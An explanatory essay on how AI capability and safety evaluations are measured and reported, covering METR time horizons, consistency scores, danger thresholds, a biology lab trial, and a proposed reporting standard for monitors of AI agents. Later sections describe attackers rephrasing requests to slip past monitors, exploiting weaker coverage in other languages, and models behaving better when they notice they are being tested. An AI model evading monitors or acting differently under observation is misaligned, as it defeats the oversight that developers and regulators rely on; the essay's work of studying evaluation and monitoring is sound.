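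*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines those human times. METR averages only the successful attempts, which leaves out people who ran out of time or gave up. Accounting for their failures lengthens the estimated task times and raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR's testers were systematically faster or slower than typical professionals, by about as much as one person usually differs from another, every horizon could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

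### Right once, or right every time

A 50% success rate on two-hour tasks could mean that a model always completes the same half and fails the rest, or that it has a 50% chance of completing each one. GPT-5 was between the two. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

The difference matters to anyone who can try again. Suppose the model has a 50% chance of success on each attempt at a task in the mixed third. In four attempts, it would succeed at least once on 65% of all tasks and all four times on 35%. If every task were a coin toss, those figures would be 94% and 6%. Researchers write the chance of at least one success in k attempts as pass@k, and the chance that all k succeed as pass^k. Someone who can recognise a correct answer, for example by running a program against tests, can use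 pass@k, but a company that wants to send a model's answers straight to customers needs pass^k.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured both single-try accuracy and consistency on 544 short questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, and the four questions in each family differ slightly in wording, layout or detail. The Google researchers ran each question six times and estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try but averaged 86% on the stricter test.

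| | Right on a single try | Right on all 4 tries at a question | Right on all 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.1% | 93.7% | 79.1% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by less than 7 percentage points in the first column and by more than 29 in the last. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon swap ranks, though the gaps between them are small enough to be due to chance.

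If tries were independent, a model with 97.8% accuracy would get 16 in a row right only 70% of the time. Astra does so 92.4% of the time because its mistakes are concentrated on a few questions it always gets wrong. For the same reason, giving it four tries instead of one raises its chance of at least one correct answer only from 97.8% to 97.9%. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in the last column comes from questions a model sometimes gets right, where retrying can help. The other half comes from questions it always fails.

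Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a panel of models had failed, so the models look less reliable than they would on a random set of easy questions. They also counted refusals as failures, which lowered the last figure for Opus 5.5 from 67.4% to 63.0%. Four people, working without tools, attempted one question from each family, and all four were right on 86 of the 136 questions, or 63%. This result isn't directly comparable with the models' scores, because four people are not the same as four tries by one person, but it suggests that requiring success on every try would lower human scores too.

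### Benchmark tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. In its November update, METR also tried tasks that call for judgement, and the results were worse. AI models designed evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The 27-hour figure doesn't cover such work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) had already covered areas outside software, such as self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. Horizons grew exponentially there too, but from different starting points, and METR expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all paid work.

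*Research acceleration* (2026) presents OpenAI's results from its own research staff. Agents completed 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). That suggests a 50% horizon of roughly two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's figure. The average also hides large differences between kinds of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models.

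*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80% success and finds a wider gap. Naam estimates that benchmark-based horizons are 33 times those for real work at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google, and concludes that forecasts based on METR's graph greatly overstate what AI can do. However, Naam inferred the benchmark-based horizons from the models' scores on another index rather than measuring them directly.

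Two differences between the kinds of task could explain a good part of the gap. METR's testers come to each task without background knowledge, as a new employee would, while OpenAI's researchers know their own systems. If a newcomer needed three times as long as an insider, a three-hour task at OpenAI would count as nine hours on METR's scale. Real tasks may also be impossible or badly described. If nobody could complete 15% of them, an agent would have to succeed on 94% of the possible ones to reach 80% overall, which would make its 80% horizon about five times shorter at the slope assumed above.

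Even so, a company deciding how much work to hand over should care more about the lower figures, since it has to deal with hopeless tasks too. Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports similarly disappointing results from the research group Epoch AI, which tried six models on its own work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, including the two that lead its capability index.

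### When a score triggers a safety decision

AI companies also set danger thresholds, levels of capability at which they promise to add stronger safeguards or hold a model back. Deciding whether a model has reached a threshold can go wrong in the same two ways as a face match. After a false alarm, the company puts safeguards on a harmless model, which costs money and annoys users, and after a miss, it releases a dangerous model without them.

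Missing a dangerous capability is usually worse than a false alarm, because a miss can harm people who never agreed to the risk, and a company can't recall a model once others have copied it. Safeguards added after a false alarm are easier to remove later. The two errors are closer in harm when a false alarm leads to a long pause, which could delay useful medicines or give a less careful competitor the lead.

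If misses are worse than false alarms, the company should compare the threshold with the upper end of the confidence interval rather than with the best estimate. If a company had promised extra safeguards at a 50% horizon of 40 hours, Claude Opus 4.6 would have been far below that threshold on its best estimate of 12 hours but well above it on the upper end of 66 hours. Such a threshold would mean little until the company said which of the two figures it would use.

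The score also depends on how many attempts the model gets. A criminal who can tell when an answer works needs only one success, so pass@k is the relevant measure. A model that completes a dangerous step in 10% of attempts has an 88% chance of completing it at least once in 20 independent attempts, yet consistency scores would make it look harmless. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) similarly argues that in scientific discovery, where a single success would be a breakthrough, raising the success rate further adds little.

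A test is good for ruling out dangerous abilities only while models still fail parts of it. By January 2026, METR's collection had few tasks that the latest models could not do, according to *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). When a model passes nearly every task, its score can't show whether its ability is just above the level of the hardest task or far beyond it. Harder tests are expensive because people have to be timed doing the tasks too. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

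Testers then rely on judgement. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) examined whether the model could fully automate AI research and development. METR was "uncertain" but thought this unlikely. It based this view partly on a difficult programming task and partly on what Anthropic's staff told it, not on whether a score crossed a threshold.

### What a trial with 153 novices can rule out

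OpenAI and Anthropic have both based biology thresholds on how much a model would help people with little training. Answers to written questions are weak evidence of that, because laboratory work also takes manual skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested this with a randomised trial in a real laboratory. In the trial, 77 novices could use the internet and AI models from mid-2025, while 76 others could use only the internet. A core set of tasks was completed by 5.2% of the group with AI and 6.6% of the internet-only group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

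Those percentages represent four and five people. From these counts, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 10 percentage points worse with AI to about 7 points better. The trial is therefore good evidence that the models didn't raise the completion rate from 7% to 20%, but it can't rule out that they doubled it to 13%. A trial of this size would miss a true doubling roughly three times in four.

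The results look slightly different when the tasks are considered separately. In growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the interval for the difference ran from about 2 points worse with AI to 29 points better. When Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI may have reduced people's chances or more than doubled them, but the best guess is a modest benefit.

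"No significant difference" is also an odd basis for a safety decision, because a smaller trial is more likely to produce that result. The UK laboratory's criterion for equitability has the same problem. A developer could instead decide in advance how large a benefit to novices would be unacceptable, then require a trial large enough to rule it out. This trial, for example, was too small to rule out a doubling.

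The result also applies only to models that are now more than a year old. It is still a useful warning that a model can score well on written biology tests without making novices competent in the laboratory.

### Would the method notice a higher risk?

In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers didn't intend). METR's best guess was that the claim was right. But its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

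How much a verdict of "low" risk should reassure a reader depends on the miss rate of the whole assessment. Suppose, using invented figures, that a reader starts with a 20% belief that the risk is high, and that the assessment always gives a verdict of "low" when the risk is low. If it would detect a high risk 90% of the time, a "low" verdict cuts the reader's belief to about 2%. If it would detect a high risk only 30% of the time, the same verdict cuts the belief only to about 15%.

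METR agreed with Anthropic mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, and less because of their safeguards or training. Its reassurance therefore depends on capability measurements, which are becoming less precise as the models improve. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

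### What a single index can do

If a developer responds to these problems by replacing summary scores with a long table of results, simple questions often go unanswered. When one model wins on 22 tests and another on 18, readers still have to decide how much each test matters before they can say which model is better. Models from different years have rarely taken the same tests, because developers drop a test once every model passes it. An index can still compare these models by using others that took both the old tests and the new.

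Trends can also be more reliable than the scores behind them. ErnestScribbler found that METR's doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis, though the horizons themselves changed a lot. If METR's human times were all twice as long as they should be, a measured rise from 1 hour to 27 would be an actual rise from half an hour to 13.5, which is the same number of doublings. The trend would change only if that factor varied with the length of the task. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has called METR's benchmark the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

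Researchers also use indices to test whether progress is speeding up. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers can easily train models to improve. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, progress at Anthropic has been about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. Mowshowitz (2026) reports an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative from that report.

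"Twice as fast" assumes that every point on the index is worth the same. Suppose an index rises from 100 to 110 in one year and from 110 to 130 in the next. The pace of progress has doubled if all points are worth the same, but it hasn't changed if points above 110 represent half as much improvement. Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units like degrees Celsius, so scores can be used to rank models roughly but can't be used to measure how much better one is. For example, Fithian found that going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

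That objection is strong against claims about the exact pace of progress, but weaker against using an index as an alarm, because a danger threshold only requires that more dangerous models score higher.

### A limit based on perplexity

A proposal from OpenAI's leaders depends on that order. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

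Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and the passage has N tokens, then:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity is better. The measure is attractive for an agreement between rivals because it needs no human testers or AI judges, and it can still show small improvements after models have passed every exam.

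Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which published the company's perplexity figures and offered to work with others on the idea. Kaplan argued that perplexity leaves out much of what makes models capable, and that a limit on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. This training rewards a model for completing tasks, so it can make the model much better at programming but no better at predicting ordinary text. A company could stay within the limit while its models grew more dangerous, which would be a miss, the worse kind of error.

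Kaplan also objected that the measure is easy to game. One way is to change how the text is divided into tokens. Suppose a model gives a passage a probability of e^−2000. If its developer divides the passage into 1,000 tokens, the perplexity is e², or 7.4. If the developer uses longer tokens and divides it into 800, the perplexity is e^2.5, or 12.2. The model would look weaker although it predicts the passage equally well. Regulators could prevent this by averaging over characters instead of tokens, and they could also choose the text themselves and keep it secret. They would find it harder to stop a developer from training a model to predict ordinary text badly while leaving its other skills intact.

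Anthropic isn't a neutral critic, since any such limit would bind it, but its objection about reinforcement learning doesn't depend on its motives. Perplexity could still be one of several warning signs, because a sharp improvement in prediction would be a reason to test a model more closely. If perplexity were the only measure, a dangerous model could pass too easily.

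## What should an AI evaluation report so that the trade-offs stay visible?

Readers need to know how testers produced the scores in a report, and publishing more scores won't help without that information. Biometric engineers can follow the ISO/IEC 19795-1 standard, but AI developers are further behind. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds no agreed way to judge whether those safeguards work or to compare them between models. The failures in face recognition and AI testing suggest what a report should include.

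### Nine things to report

1. The rule for an alarm, a pass or a harmful answer, with its threshold, who set it, and whether they set it before seeing the results. The Delhi Police gave no reason for choosing 80%. A tester who waits for the results can pick the most flattering threshold, as anyone could by checking Cognitec's software for biased false matches only at 0.85.
2. Both error rates, at the threshold in use and at several others. OpenAI published the share of high-risk cases that its GPT-5.6 monitor flagged, but not the share of harmless ones. A single pair of rates isn't enough either, because the better of two classifiers can depend on the threshold, as Chegini and colleagues found.
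3. The base rate in the test, an estimate of the base rate in use, and the precision that follows from each. A British police force could keep to the national guidance on false alerts per face while most of its alerts were wrong.
4. The cases in the test, how testers chose them, which ones they left out and which runs failed. One activation monitor ranked familiar requests almost perfectly but did little better than chance on requests that Mishra and colleagues had reworded.
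5. The unit of counting and the number of attempts. A false alarm rate of 5% per attempt becomes 64% over twenty independent attempts, as Gao calculates.
6. Results for each important subgroup at the same threshold. For an AI system, a subgroup can be a subject, a language or a profession. Fable 5's safeguards triggered in under 5% of all sessions, but they blocked 36% of the harmless academic questions in a small outside test.
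7. A confidence interval based on independent cases, with an upper bound beside any zero. GPT-6 Astra's record of no cheating in five chess games is compatible with a true rate of up to 45%.
8. The weights or costs behind any summary figure. Accuracy gives both kinds of error equal weight, and Gray Swan's cheating rate does the same for its 25 scenarios.
9. Every later change to the threshold, with its date and the error rates at the new setting. The public learned of the British police's threshold reversal more than a year after it happened.

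Gao proposes something similar, a "contract" with eight fields, for monitors that read a model's activations. The fields include the unit used to count alarms, the data behind the threshold, and burdens such as delay and reviewers' time. A result for one unit or group of users applies to another only if the tester can justify assuming that nothing relevant has changed.

### A "99% accurate" monitor, described in full

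Suppose a company advertises a monitor for AI agents as "99% accurate". The monitor has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%, and it checks a million tasks, 100 of them harmful. It catches 80 of the 100 and raises 9,999 false alarms, so it classifies 989,981 tasks correctly, or 99.0%. A monitor that never raised an alarm would be 99.99% accurate.

A company that followed the list could replace its slogan with something like this (the further details are invented too):

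> The monitor scores each of an agent's actions from 0 to 1 and raises an alarm on a task if any action scores 0.70 or more. The company's safety team chose that threshold before the test, using separate data, because it considers missing a harmful task about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. In the test, the monitor caught 400 of 500 harmful tasks (80%, with a 95% confidence interval of 76% to 83%) and wrongly flagged 200 of 20,000 harmless ones (1.0%, interval 0.9% to 1.1%). Specialists wrote the harmful tasks, each from a different scenario, and the harmless ones came from 20,000 different customers. The agent attempted each task once. It crashed on ten more harmful tasks, which these figures leave out; counting them as misses would lower the 80% to 78%. At the same threshold, the monitor flagged 110 of 1,000 harmless computer security tasks (11%) and 90 of the other 19,000 harmless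 tasks (0.5%). In the test, 67% of alarms were correct, because one task in 41 was harmful. The company expects about 100 harmful tasks per million in real use, where 0.8% of alarms would be correct. That share would be 0.08% if the true number is 10 per million, and 7.4% if it is 1,000. The company will publish any change to the threshold within a week, with the error rates at the new setting.

It would also publish results at other thresholds. For a million tasks with 100 harmful ones, and five minutes of a reviewer's time per alarm, they might be:

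| Threshold | Harmful tasks caught | False alarms | Precision | Accuracy | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alarms at all | 0 | 0 | none | 99.99% | 0 |
| 0.90 | 55 | 1,000 | 5.2% | 99.9% | 88 |
| 0.70 | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% | 99.0% | 840 |
| 0.50 | 92 | 49,995 | 0.2% | 95.0% | 4,174 |

Accuracy falls each time a lower threshold lets the monitor catch more harmful tasks. The table also lets a reader check the company's choice of threshold against how much worse the company says a miss is than a false alarm. Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.70 catches 25 more harmful tasks and adds about 9,000 false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 360 times as bad as a false alarm. Lowering it again to 0.50 catches 12 more and adds about 40,000 false alarms, so a miss would have to be more than about 3,300 times as bad. Of these three thresholds, a company that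 considers a miss 1,000 times as bad should therefore choose 0.70, while a customer who considers it 100 times as bad should ask for 0.90.

A precision of 0.8% may be good enough if something cheaper than a person checks the alarms first. If a second monitor kept 90% of the correct alarms and 1% of the false ones, people would see about 172 alarms, of which 72 would be correct. This assumes that the two monitors make unrelated mistakes. OpenAI's two cybersecurity checks seem to miss nearly all the same cases, so the company would need to test the monitors together.

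The 20 missed tasks are harder to check in real use. If reviewers read 10,000 unflagged tasks at random, they would have less than a one in five chance of finding any of the 20. The company could instead add harmful tasks of its own to those the monitor sees and count how many it catches, much as the UK laboratory sent volunteers past police cameras.

### How current guidance compares

Four sets of guidance overlap with the list. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a checklist for the reports that AI companies publish with new models, drawn up after consulting 23 experts. It covers benchmarks on chemical and biological weapons, and its best items concern decisions. A company should state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability, and which findings would prove its conclusions wrong. It should also disclose whether it registered those conditions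 in advance, how long its staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreement among them.

NIST's draft AI 800-2 covers benchmarks more generally. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced it in January 2026 as voluntary guidance, and Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) goes through its practices one by one. NIST wants evaluators to estimate both the uncertainty from randomness in a model's answers and the uncertainty from the choice of test questions. It also suggests they consider publishing results for each test item as well as totals, and it lists releasing full transcripts as an emerging practice.

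Publishing the score and correct label for every case would help readers more than most of the other practices, because anyone could then work out the error rates at another threshold, for another subgroup or with another base rate. Readers who have only the totals depend on the calculations the company chose to make.

The Princeton researchers support most of the draft but think it focuses too much on accuracy. In an accuracy score, returning a file in the wrong format counts the same as deleting a company's database. They would also report how severe the failures are and run every task several times. In their own study, they ran each task five times and found that the reliability of 14 leading models had improved much less than their accuracy.

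The third set of guidance, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), mostly organises existing information. It combines data on models, benchmarks and test runs into one record, so that a reader can trace a headline score to the subset and scoring rule behind it. Evaluators can leave fields blank. The team used the system to audit about 100,000 published results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outside tester had both reported results, the developers had filled in none of these fields and the outside testers 16.6%. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one organisation had reported a result, so readers usually had nothing to compare it with.

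The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has more legal force than the others, although it too is voluntary. Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following the code or in another way. The European Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The code requires evaluations to have internal validity (the result reflects what the testers meant to vary), external validity (it holds outside the test) and reproducibility, according to *Best Practice* (2026) from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU.

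The closest matches to the nine requirements are:

| Requirement | STREAM | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Decision rule, threshold and timing | Results that would rule a danger in or out, and any advance registration | Reuel and colleagues leave commitments made before a run to separate registration systems |
| Both error rates | Typical and best scores, but no false positive rate | The International Network notes that a tester may favour precision or recall, depending on the purpose |
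| Base rates and precision | No item | The International Network wants test conditions to resemble real use |
| Test cases, exclusions and failed runs | Number and type of questions, an example, the model version and active safeguards, but no item on exclusions | Reuel and colleagues include run logs in their framework |
| Unit of counting and attempts | Number of runs | The NIST draft discusses the number of trials per question |
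| Subgroups at the same threshold | No item | The NIST draft suggests results for each question |
| Uncertainty | An uncertainty measure | The NIST draft separates two sources of uncertainty |
| Costs behind a summary | No item | Princeton University asks for the severity of failures |
| Later threshold changes | No item | The EU code commits companies to keep assessing their safeguards |

Uncertainty and the design of test questions get the most attention in this guidance, while false positives, base rates and threshold changes get little. All of the guidance except the EU code is mainly about measuring what a model can do. A test of biological knowledge has no harmless cases to flag by mistake, which probably explains why McCaslin and colleagues didn't ask for a false positive rate. They expect their checklist to extend easily to other subjects, but a company that used it for a classifier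 would have to add that rate.

The EU code comes closest to covering changes after release. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) treats evaluation as part of a model's whole life, and companies that sign it recognise the importance of continuously assessing their safeguards. But a commitment to keep testing doesn't necessarily mean outsiders will find out when somebody moves a threshold.

Medicine has gone further, with guidelines for particular kinds of study. *Frontier Lag* (2026) lists several, including STARD-AI, for studies of how accurately an AI system diagnoses disease. Diagnostic tests can make the same two errors as monitors, so guidelines for diagnostic tests may be a better model for classifiers than any of the benchmark guides.

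### The American deadline of January 31, 2027

Six companies have agreed with the White House to have "minimum internal standards" for technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By the end of December, each company is to form a safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its controls. By the end of January, each also aims to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

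None of the five commitments requires a company to publish test results, thresholds or error rates. The companies could put reporting rules in their internal standards, and their auditors could ask to see the figures, but outsiders have no assurance that either will happen. The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline.

In October, the government's AI task force asked for a different kind of report when it told companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Incident reports are useful, but they can only cover failures that somebody notices. If the hypothetical monitor missed 20 harmful tasks and nobody found them, the company would have no incidents to report.

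### Where the comparison with biometrics breaks down

Testers of face recognition can find out whether two photographs show the same person, but people who test AI often can't settle whether an answer is harmful, because reasonable reviewers disagree. Similarly, NTIA, a US government agency, says that designing a test for discrimination by AI systems is a technical matter, but that law and social norms determine what counts as discrimination.

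Suppose three reviewers read 1,000 requests. All three call 60 of them harmful, and they disagree about another 40. A monitor flags 50 of the 60, 12 of the disputed 40 and 8 of the remaining 900. Its error rates then depend on how many reviewers have to agree:

| | Harmful if all three agree | Harmful if at least one thinks so |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 83% | 62% |
| False positive rate | 2.1% | 0.9% |
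| Precision | 71% | 89% |

A company could choose the first definition to advertise a higher detection rate, or the second to advertise higher precision. The report should therefore include the definition, some borderline cases, how much reviewers agreed, and the error rates under a narrow and a broad definition. If the two sets of rates are close, the choice of definition doesn't matter much for that test.

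Many AI outputs, such as refusals, come without a score on which to set a threshold. Testers can still report both error rates, as OpenAI does. They can also vary the settings the operator controls, such as the instructions to the model or the grade at which a judge calls an answer harmful, and report both rates for each setting.

If a language model answers only "safe" or "unsafe", testers can sometimes create a score by asking about the same request ten times and counting the "unsafe" answers. They can then set the threshold anywhere from one "unsafe" answer to ten, but this takes ten times as many queries. It may not help when false alarms must be rare, because a model that is confidently wrong about a harmless request will answer "unsafe" every time, and the request will be flagged at every threshold.

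People also keep finding new uses for general-purpose models, whereas an airport gate does the same job every day. In *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft on testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), NIST proposes building a separate assessment for each organisation's needs. That would make results more relevant to each one but harder to compare across organisations. Developers could publish results on a common set of tasks, and each buyer could add tests on its own tasks.

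A report on such a system also needs a date and a way to tell when its figures no longer hold. When harmful tasks are rare, a change in the share of tasks flagged is a simple warning sign. The invented monitor flags 1.008% of all tasks, almost exactly its false positive rate. If that share rose to 1.5%, an increase in harmful tasks could explain it only if there were more than 6,000 extra ones per million, over 60 times the expected number. More likely, users have started giving the agent harmless tasks that confuse the monitor, which reviewers could confirm by reading a sample of alarms. Reviewers can't use the share of tasks flagged to detect a drop in the true positive rate, though, because losing all 80 correct alarms per million tasks would hardly change the total.

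Adversaries make the true positive rate even less stable. Few people wear masks to fool a police camera, but some chatbot users will rephrase a request for hours. If an attacker has a 20% chance of avoiding the invented monitor on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, five attempts give a 67% chance of avoiding it at least once. If the company closes the account after the first alarm, an attacker with a single harmful request succeeds only if the first attempt avoids the monitor, which is a 20% chance. A report should therefore describe what happens after an alarm. It should also give a separate detection rate for determined attackers, and state how much time, how many attempts and what knowledge of the system the testers allowed them. The FIDO Alliance already separates ordinary impostors from people with fake fingerprints in this way.

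Even that rate is only weak evidence of how well the system will withstand future attacks. It is mainly useful as an upper limit on how much protection to expect, since real attackers may find methods that the testers didn't.

Finally, a model may notice that it is being tested. McCaslin and colleagues note that Volkswagen deliberately manipulated its emissions tests. But an AI model could behave better during tests even if nobody at the company intended it, as peralice's experiment with Claude Fable 5.2 suggests. The EU code requires companies to use test methods that minimise "model deception during model evaluation", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

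Testers can report how often the model mentions being tested, and run the same tasks with and without obvious signs of a test. If the model misbehaves much less often in one version, that would be a reason to distrust the lower rate. A small gap is weaker evidence that the results can be trusted, because the model may have recognised both versions as tests. Companies should also compare test results with what their monitors find in ordinary use, allowing for the fact that real tasks offer fewer chances to misbehave.

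### Would published thresholds help attackers?

Companies reasonably worry that publishing all this will help attackers, but the threshold is useful mainly to attackers who can see the monitor's scores. If they know the threshold is 0.70, they can keep editing a request until it scores 0.69. Most attackers see only whether the system blocked them, which they can learn without knowing the threshold. Publishing the threshold is riskier for a monitor that anyone can download, because attackers can then compute the scores themselves.

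Details of what the monitor misses would be more useful to attackers. If a company reported that its monitor catches 97% of requests in English and 40% in another language, attackers would know which language to use. The same figures would help customers and critics, so informing them conflicts with keeping the information from attackers.

False positive rates are much safer to publish. A virologist needs to know how often the system blocks harmless questions about viruses, and an attacker gains little from knowing this. Companies could therefore publish false positive rates for every subgroup and the overall true positive rate, but keep the breakdown of true positive rates by attack private.

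Someone outside the company should still see the parts of a report that are withheld from the public. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's AI Safety Institute, suggests three levels of disclosure. The public gets enough to understand the results, trusted bodies such as governments get more sensitive information, and developers get details of the weaknesses they need to fix. McCaslin and colleagues add that the public report should include the third party's statement about the withheld details. Without that statement, readers can't tell whether the details were withheld because they are dangerous or because they are embarrassing.

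An auditor could confirm that the company runs its monitor at the threshold it tested, and could check the excluded cases and failed runs. Companies now vouch for most of this themselves. *Beyond Training* (2026) examines evaluation tools from three technology vendors and finds that none of the tools cryptographically signs its results. A signature would make it harder to alter results after a test, though it couldn't show that the test was fair.

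Auditors also depend on the company, which chooses and pays them, and they may see only what it gives them. METR thought less of Anthropic's monitoring after seeing the withheld examples, which is a good reason to give outsiders access and shows how much a public report can differ from the evidence behind it. An auditor that brings its own test cases depends less on the company. NIST launched a programme in July 2026 that tests models on data their developers haven't seen, starting with models that interpret images, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

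Companies could also report results at fixed false positive rates. Each would publish the share of harmful tasks its monitor catches when it flags 1% of harmless tasks, and again when it flags 0.1%. NIST compares face recognition products in a similar way. Companies could then keep their raw thresholds secret, and readers would lose little, because a score of 0.70 on one company's scale isn't comparable to 0.70 on another's.

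This works only if everyone uses the same harmless tasks, because the choice of tasks can reverse a comparison, as Mishra and colleagues found. The shared set would also have to be large. By the rule of 30, measuring a false positive rate of 0.1% to within about 30% requires roughly 30,000 independent harmless tasks. A company may also run its monitor at a false positive rate other than 1% or 0.1%, so it would still have to publish both error rates at the setting it uses.

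### Do full reports cost too much?

Much of the list takes almost no extra work to report, because whoever ran the test already knows the threshold, who chose it, how many attempts the model had and which runs crashed. McCaslin and colleagues supply a three-page template for STREAM. Reuel and colleagues note that earlier documentation forms never became widespread, so they designed their system to extract most of its information automatically from existing sources.

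Labelled cases, repeated runs and subgroups are the expensive parts. Labelling the 20,500 tasks in the invented test at five minutes each would take about 1,700 hours, roughly twice the time needed to review the alarms from one million tasks. A company whose agents handle a million tasks a day could easily afford this, but a university laboratory might not be able to.

Statistical precision also requires many test questions. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. If a second model gets 87, the difference could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, testers would need about 1,250 questions for each model, assuming separate sets of independent questions.

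It would be unreasonable to demand the same test from everyone. ISED suggests matching disclosure to the risk, and the International Network leaves open whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice. A small tester can meet the requirements by writing "not measured" where it has no data, just as the biometric standard lets testers state that a failure rate is unknown. Readers would know that a missing subgroup result reflects a small budget rather than equal treatment. A company that relies on a monitor to justify releasing a dangerous model has a much weaker excuse for omitting the same result.

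### What about readers who need one number?

A minister or a buyer may have five minutes to compare ten products. If a report contains only curves and tables, somebody else will choose a number for them, and it may well be the accuracy. Reuel and colleagues try to help by offering separate views of the same record for researchers and policymakers. NIST (2025) has tried "measurement trees", which combine many results into a summary whose parts readers can inspect.

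Another approach is to allow a single rating but control how people quote it. *AgentStripes* (2026) rates AI agents in stripes. Assessors must give the range, method and date with each rating, and say whether they are the developer, a customer or an independent party. Under its rules, a "bare stripe count is not a result". Journalists can ignore such a rule, but a regulator could make companies follow it in their advertising.

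For someone choosing between products for one purpose, the most defensible single number is an expected cost. At the company's ratio of 1,000 to 1, the invented monitor costs about 30,000 units per million tasks at a threshold of 0.70 (20 misses at 1,000 units each, plus 9,999 false alarms at one unit each). It costs about 46,000 at 0.90, about 58,000 at 0.50, and 100,000 if it never raises an alarm. Unlike accuracy, expected cost ranks a working monitor above one that never raises an alarm. But the figure would mislead a buyer with a different base rate or different costs, so the company would have to publish those assumptions beside it.

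Instead of "99% accurate", a headline or advertisement can give the essential figures in one sentence: "In our test, the monitor caught 80% of harmful tasks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones; in use, we expect about one alarm in 126 to be correct."
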